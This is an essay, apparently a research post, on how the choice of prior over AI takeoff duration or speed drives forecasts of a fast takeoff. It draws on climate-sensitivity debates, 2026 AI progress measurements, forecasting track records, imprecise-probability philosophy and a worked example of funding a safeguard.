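| 1/4 | 2.5% | 21% | 75% |
| 4 | 29% | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 120 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

A forecaster who starts with the lowest prior on a short takeoff needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 120 to reach the highest prior. The longest takeoff in the range is 120 times as long as the shortest, so the odds of a short takeoff under a uniform prior over speed are 120 times the odds under a uniform prior over duration. This holds wherever we draw the line between short and long takeoffs. If the minimum were an hour instead of a month, the forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of about 88,000.

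Evidence multiplies all three sets of odds by the same factor, so the highest odds remain 120 times the lowest however much evidence arrives. The percentages converge only because odds of 100 to 1 and 12,000 to 1 are both close to certainty. The forecaster needs enough evidence to move all three probabilities to the same side of the threshold for a decision. If a government would prepare for a fast takeoff at 20%, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 is enough to bring all three above that threshold. If it would act only at 50%, it needs a ratio of almost 10.

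We can also treat the choice of scale as if it were evidence. Suppose the probability of some observation is inversely proportional to the takeoff's duration, T, so it is twice as likely in a six-month takeoff as in a twelve-month one. Updating on it turns a uniform prior over duration into the log-uniform prior, and updating on a second such observation gives a uniform prior over speed. Someone who prefers 52% to 9% has the same credences as a person who began at 9% and then made one such observation, so it is fair to ask what evidence they have for the higher figure.

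The prior can also affect the likelihood ratio. The factor of four treated all short takeoffs alike. Suppose the evidence is instead four times as probable for takeoffs of up to three months as for any others. Takeoffs that fast make up 18% of the short takeoffs under a uniform prior over duration, 44% under the log-uniform prior and 73% under a uniform prior over speed. The likelihood ratios for "at most a year" are then 1.5, 2.3 and 3.2 respectively, and the updated probabilities are 14%, 72% and 97%.

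Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of four, would have a combined ratio of 256, which is more than enough. But independent evidence is hard to find, and five commentaries on one measurement at one company should count as only one piece of evidence.

### Flat priors for climate sensitivity

Climate scientists had the same problem with much better data. Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It depends on the feedback λ, the extra heat that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so roughly

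S = 3.7 ÷ λ

S and λ are inversely related, like volume and density or duration and speed. Some researchers in the 2000s nevertheless treated a uniform prior over S as the neutral starting point. Frame and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probability distribution for sensitivity depended critically on such assumptions as well as the observations. The choice of prior had the greatest effect on the upper tail, which matters most for judging the risk of dangerous warming.

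Suppose measurements put λ at 2.3, with a standard error of 0.7. A uniform prior over λ then gives a probability of less than 1% that S exceeds 6°C. A uniform prior over S from 0 to 10°C gives 7%, and extending that prior to 20°C gives 14%. The prior determines the relative probabilities of values that the data cannot distinguish, and sensitivities of 10°C and 20°C correspond to feedbacks of 0.37 and 0.185, which are much too close together for a measurement with an error of 0.7 to separate.

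Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, concluded that the uniform prior over S was unacceptable. Most of the recent estimates had given a sensitivity above 6°C more than a 5% chance. But a uniform prior from 0 to 20°C gives it a 70% chance before any data are considered, and few scientists had ever thought it nearly that likely. Using priors they considered reasonable, Annan and Hargreaves found an upper 95% limit close to 4°C, and certainly well below 6°C.

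Frame and colleagues had instead proposed letting the purpose of the forecast determine the prior. This is awkward for takeoff because a planner who wants to know how long takeoff will last would start with a 9% probability that T is at most a year, while one who wants to know how fast it will go would start with 92% for the same event.

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity* (Sherwood et al., 2020) took a later, more modest approach. Its main calculation used a uniform prior over feedbacks and gave a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. When the calculation was repeated under other assumptions, including a uniform prior over climate sensitivity itself, the range stayed within 2.0 to 5.7°C. The choice of prior still affected the upper end, but by about one degree, because the assessment combined several lines of evidence, from satellite records to ancient climates.

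A forecaster of takeoff can report results under more than one prior, as in the climate case, but doesn't have the kind of evidence that made the climate results agree. The climate case also suggests that disagreement about T will last longest over slow takeoffs. Takeoffs of five and ten years differ in average speed by only 1/120 of the takeoff per month, so a rough measurement of pace would do little to distinguish them.

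### Evidence on the present pace of progress

By late 2026 there is considerable evidence about how fast AI is improving and how much it helps researchers. The best-known measure of improvement is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

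These are mostly tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is relevant to when T begins, because a company can't replace all its researchers until AI can also choose what is worth researching.

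In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the growth in researchers' use of agents. In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title gave success rates for agents working on its research on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

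In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that such figures undermine the steeper forecasts. Naam compares records of work inside OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's tasks. From June to October, the length of task that agents at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those projections or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Naam attributes this to test-makers choosing clear-cut tasks because they can score them automatically, whereas real research is messy. The argument is persuasive about agents' current abilities but weaker as a forecast of their progress, since OpenAI's own success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

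METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to measuring feedback from AI to AI research. According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its assessment.

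A small experiment gives similar evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task whose goal was easy to measure.

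### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

Forecasters need a model to turn measurements like these into a date or a duration. The AI Futures Project divides the path into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster until it runs short of computing power. In the second, AI improves in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, human researchers become obsolete and T begins. In the third, AI improves itself. The fastest takeoffs usually require taste to improve quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns parameter r describes the same balance. The forecasters had data to support only some of the model's inputs and chose the others by intuition.

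The forecasters have revised their results three times in 2026, mostly changing the date when takeoff begins. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed.

That measure had become a weak point. METR had observed in February that one of the model's 33 parameters, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a mildly encouraging sign. Their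 own medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

The August revision also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the forecasters added the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software. Halstead also adjusted for the automation of chip production, which the model leaves out, by giving each simulated takeoff a maximum length. This was drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. These four options are another partition. If the list had also included three years, the share of simulations with a limit of five years or less would have been three in five instead of two in four.

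The November revision followed METR's study. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was by then speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. The forecasters then approximated a Bayesian update by keeping the old probabilities for the inputs, running the simulation many times, and looking only at the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

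Keeping only the runs that match an observation is sound, but it relies on a part of the prior that nobody had much reason to examine. If few runs match, the conclusion depends on unusual combinations of inputs that happened to produce the observed result, and another prior with the same median might have contained different combinations. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also made several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

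Mowshowitz had already expected a speed-up of about that size and made only minor changes after reading the same study. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. How far people update on a piece of evidence depends on how probable they thought it was under each hypothesis.

### How little of this measures T

Almost all of these observations are about the approach to T, and inferring a shorter takeoff from a faster approach is a further step.

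The changing assessments of AI 2027 show how unreliable that step can be. In that scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and calculated that at this rate the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. In November, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who scaled the length of takeoff by current progress would have shortened their estimate from well over a year in February to less than a year in November, although no one had observed any part of a takeoff.

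Forethought's model gives a rough estimate of how much the present speed-up should shift the prior. With log-uniform priors for r and for the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32, the model gave a 59% chance that T is under a year. AI already speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 while people still do part of the research, so the low end of that range now looks doubtful. Ruling out initial speed-ups below 4 raises the chance from 59% to 67%, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. This ratio raises the three original priors to 12%, 60% and 94%.

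The cut at 4 is a guess, and other evidence counts against a short T. Training runs take time, real research tasks are messier than tests, and AI still lags in judgement. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is more directly relevant, because a shortage of computing power or ideas would make a takeoff last for years. But METR looked only twelve months ahead, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. On balance, the evidence of 2026 seems to modestly favour a short takeoff. Even a generous likelihood ratio of four would leave the three priors at 29%, 81% and 98%, so the answer still depends largely on the forecaster's choice of scale.

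Some of the most striking forecasts already include an assumption about speed. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. Most of the uncertainty that a prior for T has to cover is about whether AI can do this, so we can't count the model's result as further evidence that T is short.

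### What the record of AI forecasts can say

Forecasters' track records are another kind of evidence. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and the superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

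This counts against treating the slower forecast as the safe one. Superforecasters typically begin with base rates and adjust them cautiously, and over this period they adjusted too little. The same worry applies to a prior like Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036, which deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do.

Whether the record supports a short T is much less clear. The questions Todd scored were about revenue and benchmarks over 18 months, and none was about what happens after AI takes over AI research. The misses are also not independent. If AI improved faster than expected for one underlying reason, forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue would all have been too low, and dozens of errors would amount to little more than one observation. Company leaders, by contrast, overshot slightly, and reality fell behind the bold AI 2027 scenario in its first year. A forecaster learning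 from the whole record would move away from the cautious end, but not all the way to the boldest forecast.

### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to test views about takeoff years before it happens. People who expect a slow takeoff, in his sense, think AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while those who expect a fast one think AI will have had a smaller effect by then but rarely say how small. He supposed that, on the fast view, annual revenue from general AI systems just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million, about what a ten-person project might earn, to $10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten in between, which is a log-uniform prior.

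On the slow view, revenue is certain to pass through every level in that range. On the fast view, takeoff might come at any of them, so each level passed without a takeoff is evidence against the fast view.

| Annual revenue reached without takeoff | Probability on the fast view | Likelihood ratio for the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 |

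Christiano expected revenue of around $1 billion in 2023. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Someone who began with even odds should therefore now give the fast view a 25% probability.

A critic who leaned towards fast takeoff objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he hadn't made. He argued that a belief about how a future kind of AI will behave need not imply anything about the income of present systems, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. It would be absurd to say that the law predicts a log-uniform range of half-lives and then penalize it for being inaccurate. Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed is different, because it implies that earlier systems won't transform the world first. The critic must then hold that AI revenue will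 stop growing before it reaches a world-transforming level. He can put all the probability of stopping between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but he needs to give some reason for choosing that range.

The critic's second point is more serious. He argued that everyone knew long ago that AI could earn $1 billion a year, since translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion, so passing that level should not count against anyone's view. If the range for the fast view starts at $1 billion, then reaching $100 billion yields a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3. Christiano was willing to extend the top of the original range to $100 trillion, which gives 2.3. If we spread the probability evenly over dollars instead of factors of ten, $100 billion is only 1% of the way to $10 trillion and the ratio is 1.01. The test therefore requires a choice of scale and range, as the prior for T does, and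 its result can depend just as heavily on that choice.

Christiano's "slow" and "fast" also don't correspond to a long or short T. A world in which AI earns trillions before it can fully automate AI research counts as slow by his test, yet the remaining step to superintelligence could take a few months. His own warnings illustrate the difference. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted him as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people.

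A similar test for T would need a measure that should behave differently before a short takeoff than before a long one. If takeoff will last months because software improvements feed on themselves, the time needed to double software efficiency should keep shrinking, even at a company whose computing power for experiments stays the same. If a shortage of computing power will stretch takeoff over years, the gains should level off while AI does a growing share of the research. AI companies already hold most of the data needed to compare the two predictions, including the records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power that METR saw at Anthropic.

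## Giving one probability, a range or none

Under the three scales, the probability of a fast takeoff (T of at most a year) was originally 9%, 52% and 92%, and these probabilities remain far apart after updating on the evidence of 2026. Someone who can't eliminate any of the three priors can give one probability, the full range or none. The examples below use the original figures.

### Probabilities without numbers

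Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value. One of his examples was a court case about a beauty contest. A woman had reached the last 50 competitors for 12 prizes, then lost her chance to compete through the organiser's fault. The jury awarded her £100, and a judge on appeal put her chance of a prize at about one in four. Keynes pointed out that the evidence also included the organiser's taste in beauty and the woman's first place in her own district, which nobody could turn into a number. The court reached one in four by ignoring this evidence for the sake of rough justice.

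Keynes thought that we sometimes can't say which of two probabilities is greater, or whether they are equal. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. He considered it rational then to decide arbitrarily whether to take an umbrella and "to waste no time on the debate".

On this view, we can still make some comparisons about takeoff. A takeoff of under six months can't be more probable than one of under a year, because the first implies the second. But to say whether a fast takeoff is more likely than not, we have to weigh software feedback against slow training runs and scarce chips, and there may be no answer. Keynes thought we could measure a probability only by reducing the question to equally probable alternatives, and his repaired rule supplied no convincing set of them for T.

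Keynes also denied that such probabilities have numbers we just don't know. In his view, a probability relates a conclusion to particular evidence, so when we get better evidence we have a new probability and don't learn the value of the old one. Ramsey compared him to a surveyor who can't see whether a mountain hidden in mist is taller than the others, and so assigns it a "non-numerical height". Ramsey is right that failing to see a number doesn't prove that there isn't one. But his comparison assumes that a probability has a number to find, as a mountain has a height. Anyone who defends a single probability for takeoff has to explain what would make 52% correct and 40% incorrect on the same evidence.

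Keynes (1937) later applied a similar idea to economics in *The General Theory of Employment*. He contrasted roulette with matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for these, and wrote, "We simply do not know." Yet people must act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices reflect future prospects correctly, or that the majority knows better than they do. Keynes warned that such opinions can change suddenly and violently. A planner who adopts the median of published takeoff forecasts is relying on the majority, and that median could move a long way after one new study.

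### Ignorance and redescription

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, makes a stronger claim about complete ignorance, which he holds is not a probability distribution at all. He accepts the principle of indifference and blames its contradictions on the assumption that support for a proposition must be a probability. Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, sets two requirements for complete ignorance:

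- Merging or splitting the alternatives should leave them equally supported.
- A proposition and its negation should have the same support.

Suppose we know nothing about takeoff speed, and let I be the support for each of fast, moderate and slow. If we merge fast and moderate into "under three years", the merged option must have the same support as slow, which is I. It then has only as much support as fast alone. White treated a result like this as absurd in his argument about symmetrical evidence, but Norton accepts it. Ordinary probabilities can't behave this way, because two alternatives that each have probability p have probability 2p together.

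Repeating the argument gives every proposition that might be true or false the same support, I. Only certainties and contradictions differ.

Norton's example is a goblet of wine and water, mixed in a ratio somewhere between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. As with volume and density, a uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water conflicts with a uniform prior over the ratio of water to wine. The first gives a probability of 1/3 that there is more water than wine, and the second gives 2/3. The log-uniform prior gives 1/2, but it violates Norton's second requirement because it gives less than 1/2 to any narrower range of ratios with more water than wine.

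Critics can object that some propositions plainly cover more possibilities than others. Norton replies that we should imagine knowing still less, until we can't tell which description of the possibilities is right. We can do that for an imaginary goblet, but a forecaster knows how long training runs take and can't discard that knowledge. If support I applied to takeoff, the forecaster would be no more confident of a takeoff under nine years than of one under two months. Norton thinks the facts of each subject determine which rules of inference suit it, and he accepts probabilities where the facts warrant them, as with the physical chances of a coin toss. His argument does little to help a forecaster describe what they know about T, but it undermines the idea that equal thirds are a neutral way to express ignorance.

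### The amount of evidence

Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence about it. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. Suppose one study multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by four and an independent study divides them by four. A forecaster who started at 52% is still at 52%, but the weight of the evidence has increased.

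More weight doesn't always narrow the spread of possibilities. If a forecaster gives each of the three speeds a probability of one third and then learns that a moderate takeoff is impossible, the weight has increased but both extremes are still possible.

It seemed plausible to Keynes that we should consider the weight of evidence behind a probability when we act, but he found it hard to think of a clear example. He could find no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Still, a reader who sees only "52%" can't tell whether it rests on thousands of cases or on a choice of scale.

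### A set of probabilities

Keynes denied that every probability has a number, but he accepted that we can sometimes place a probability between two numbers. Imprecise credence develops this idea by representing a person's opinion as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has precise opinions. The person is more confident of one claim than another if every member is. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

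For takeoff, we can build such a committee by making the density for T proportional to 1/Tᵏ, with a different value of k for each member. A uniform prior over duration has k = 0, the log-uniform prior has k = 1, and a uniform prior over speed has k = 2. The values in between fill the gaps:

| k | Probability of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 92% |

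The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise credences because evidence is rarely rich enough to justify precise ones. If a coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, the evidence supports a credence in heads very close to 83%. If a stranger has pulled toothpaste and a jellyfish from a bag, the evidence about what will come out next is much less specific. On Joyce's view, anyone who gives a probability of exactly 0.52 for a particular item is claiming more than their evidence supports. He thinks their opinion should instead be a set containing every precise credence that is consistent with the evidence.

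A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg gives another reason to consider using a set of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue supports both choices, since the first requires blue to be less probable than red and the second requires it to be more probable. A set can include every probability for blue from 0 to 2/3, and someone who dislikes unknown chances can then prefer the two bets whose chances are known. Others explain the choices differently, for instance by suggesting that people suspect the person offering the bet knows the proportions.

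DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that we don't always have to regard one outcome as more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. When the information doesn't warrant any of these answers, he recommends suspending judgement. This differs from indifference, which is a definite opinion that the outcomes are equally likely. He thinks almost no real beliefs should be perfectly precise, but that everyday decisions seldom depend on the imprecision. The exception is decisions made for their effects on the distant future, where we may have no idea whether an action does more good than harm.

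Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find the answer silly, and Clifton concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise our beliefs should be. That conclusion is premature, because a defender of precise credences can reject the false accuracy of the last six digits and still think about 50% is the best answer. The range from 50% to 51% is also tiny compared with the range from 9% to 92%.

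DiGiovanni's proposal also has to specify which distributions belong in the set. *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, a question put to him on a forum, distinguishes two standards. The set could include every distribution that the evidence doesn't exclude, or only those we have a positive reason to take seriously. Under the first standard, the committee for T would probably include some members nearly certain of a fast takeoff and others nearly certain of a slow one. The second would require a reason to include a uniform prior over speed, and a forecaster with good reasons for or against each scale might not have needed a set.

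### White's coin

White's objection to imprecise credence uses a fair coin. In a version about takeoff, someone who knows whether takeoff will be fast writes the true answer, "fast" or "not fast", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. They paint over the coin's original markings, so that we can see the words but not which side is heads. They then toss the coin, and it lands with "fast" showing.

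Before the toss, our credence in heads was 50%. We now know that the coin landed heads if and only if takeoff will be fast, so each committee member's credence in heads must equal their credence in a fast takeoff. Our credence in heads is therefore now a range from 9% to 92%. If "not fast" had landed face up, the range would have been 8% to 91%.

White finds this absurd. We don't seem to learn anything about how the coin landed from seeing a word whose truth we can't judge. We also knew before the toss that our credence would spread whichever side came up. White appeals to the Reflection Principle, by which our credences now should match what we expect them to be later. If we know we will soon have a wide range, it seems we should have one already.

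According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that the range describes the committee's opinion incompletely. A member who is 92% confident of a fast takeoff will be 92% confident of heads if "fast" shows and 8% confident if "not fast" shows. These average 50%, so this member obeys the Reflection Principle, as does every other member. The ranges after the two results look alike, but the members who become confident of heads after one result become doubtful after the other. The toss is also more relevant than it seems, because only someone with a credence of exactly 50% in a fast takeoff can ignore it. Even a forecaster with a precise credence of 52% in a fast takeoff should move from 50% confidence in heads to 52% or 48%, depending on the result.

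Topey (2012), in *Coin flips, credences and the Reflection Principle*, argues that this reply fails. If we combine Joyce's account with the Reflection Principle, we can end up with inconsistent beliefs, so a defender of imprecision must reject the principle or accept precise credences in White's case.

Now suppose we can bet on the coin, winning $2 for heads and losing $1 for tails. Before we look, every committee member expects to gain 50 cents. After we see "fast", their expectations range from a loss of 72 cents to a gain of $1.77, so they no longer agree on whether to bet. Looking at the coin has made an easy decision hard, although we normally expect free information to help. This counts against imprecise credences, but it doesn't establish which precise credence in a fast takeoff would be right. A wide range also doesn't always indicate a lack of evidence, since we have more evidence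 after the toss than before it.

### Ranges that do not narrow

A range from 9% to 92% is wide, but it still rules out some probabilities. The range also depends on the limits we set for T. With limits of one hour and 100 years, it runs from 1% to over 99.9%. Someone with no evidence might seem to need the full range from 0% to 100%.

A range of probabilities from zero to one never narrows under Bayes' rule, because odds that run from zero to infinity still do so after we multiply them by a likelihood ratio. If we find evidence that is a million times as likely if takeoff is fast than if it isn't, a prior of one in a trillion rises only to about one in a million, and the range includes even lower priors. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

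Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that such a range prevents us from learning in some cases and conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence. For example, we should be more confident that an ordinary die will show a number below seven than that takeoff will be fast. But one member of the full committee is certain of a fast takeoff, so the committee isn't unanimous. Rinard suspects that no formal description of belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

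The statistician Peter Walley accepted that complete ignorance produces belief inertia and recommended starting with slightly narrower ranges. This only partly helps a forecaster of T. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of four, a range from 9% to 92% becomes 29% to 98%, but a range from 1% to over 99.9% only becomes 4% to over 99.9%. Sets of priors that represent more ignorance respond more slowly to evidence. We could also remove priors that gave the new evidence an extremely low probability, but then we would have to choose a threshold.

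### The case for one number

If members of a committee disagree about an action, a forecaster may not know what to do. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues from a sequence of bets that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers us two bets on takeoff, one after the other:

| Bet | Fast | Not fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
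| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

If we give a range of 9% to 92%, the expected value of each bet runs from about −$8 to +$13, so it seems permissible to refuse either bet or both. But anyone who accepts both gains $5 however takeoff goes. If we give a single probability, at least one bet has a positive expected value, so we would never refuse both.

Critics of Elga found a decision rule for probability ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. That rule has odd consequences in other cases, and some defenders of imprecision accept that refusing both is permissible. They add that the same argument would wrongly imply that every pair of goods has an exact exchange rate, because people who can't compare two very different goods can also miss a guaranteed gain over a series of choices.

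Another argument for giving one number is that we can score it. Forecasters want a strictly proper score, one on which they expect to do best by reporting their actual credences. The Brier score is one for single probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise credences. They conclude that we can't accept both Joyce's defence of imprecision and his earlier view that accuracy is what makes credences rational.

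Two simple ways to score the takeoff range both give forecasters bad incentives. The first uses the Brier score of the range's least accurate member, which is about 1.65 if takeoff is fast and 1.71 if it isn't. A forecast of 52% scores 0.46 or 0.54, so forecasters would do better to hide their uncertainty. The second uses the most accurate member. The range then scores less than 0.02 either way, but a range from 0% to 100% always gets a perfect score of 0.

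Scores are most useful when forecasters answer many questions. They can be scored on T only once, but their scores on earlier questions, such as how much AI speeds up research next year, could still show whose judgement deserves trust.

Carr (2019) accepts that unclear evidence can leave us uncertain which credence is right, but denies that this calls for an imprecise credence. A forecaster could spread probability over the three priors and take the average. Equal weights give 51%, but, as with reference classes, the answer depends on which priors are included. Leaving out the uniform prior over speed lowers the average to 31%, and leaving out the uniform prior over duration raises it to 72%.

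The philosopher Mark Kaplan objected to this kind of precision because answering 0.8 when forced to name a number doesn't mean we had a reason to choose 0.8. Reporting 51% as though the evidence singled it out would conceal the choice of priors. But defenders of ranges must similarly explain why the range begins at 9% and not 8%. Using a set of ranges, or a set of those sets, would still leave arbitrary boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends making the description only as complicated as its purpose requires. For takeoff, a forecaster could publish a best guess with the range and the priors behind it.

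### Paying for a safeguard

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a safeguard, such as a tested way to halt automated research at every AI company. If takeoff lasts more than a year, the government can build the safeguard after takeoff begins, so paying early brings no benefit. If takeoff is faster, only a safeguard bought now will be ready in time, and it will prevent a loss of L billion dollars.

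If the probability of a fast takeoff is p, the expected loss without the safeguard is p × L, so the government should pay for the safeguard if p is greater than 1/L. The table compares three ways to decide. The first uses the single probability of 52%. The second uses the range and gives a decision only if every probability in it leads to the same choice. The third uses no probabilities and avoids the worst possible outcome.

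| Loss prevented | Break-even probability | One number (52%) | Range (9% to 92%) | No number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $4 billion | 25% | Buy | No advice | Buy |
| $1.5 billion | 67% | Don't buy | No advice | Buy |
| $1.05 billion | 95% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |

If the $1 billion safeguard would prevent a loss of $20 billion, it is worth buying even under the lowest prior, so the choice of scale makes no difference. If it would prevent a loss of only $1.05 billion, it isn't worth buying even under the highest prior. A government following the rule of avoiding the worst outcome would still pay, because losing $1.05 billion is worse than spending $1 billion. Without probabilities, it can't treat an unlikely disaster differently from a likely one, so it would spend money on both. Keynes's view is less extreme than this rule. A government that could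 judge a fast takeoff more probable than one chance in 20 would have grounds to prevent the $20 billion loss, even if it couldn't give an exact probability.

The range doesn't settle whether the government should buy protection against the $4 billion loss, and a small discount wouldn't change that. If the price fell to $900 million, the break-even probability would drop from 25% to 22.5%, still well inside the range. By contrast, a government with a single credence of 25% would be indifferent at the original price and would buy at any discount.

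The government could add a rule for breaking the deadlock, such as choosing the option with the smallest expected loss under that option's least favourable prior. The largest expected loss without the safeguard is 92% of $4 billion, or about $3.7 billion, so the government would buy it. In this decision the rule has the same effect as setting the probability of a fast takeoff at 92%. If the danger came only from takeoffs longer than a year, the effect would be the same as setting it at 9%. No single probability would explain both of these cautious choices.

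Evidence could also end the deadlock. A likelihood ratio above about 3.3 in favour of a fast takeoff would raise every prior above the 25% break-even point for the $4 billion loss. A government that starts at 52% would need evidence about as strong in the other direction to change its mind. Waiting for such evidence makes sense only if takeoff is unlikely to begin in the meantime, because the government has no safeguard until it pays.
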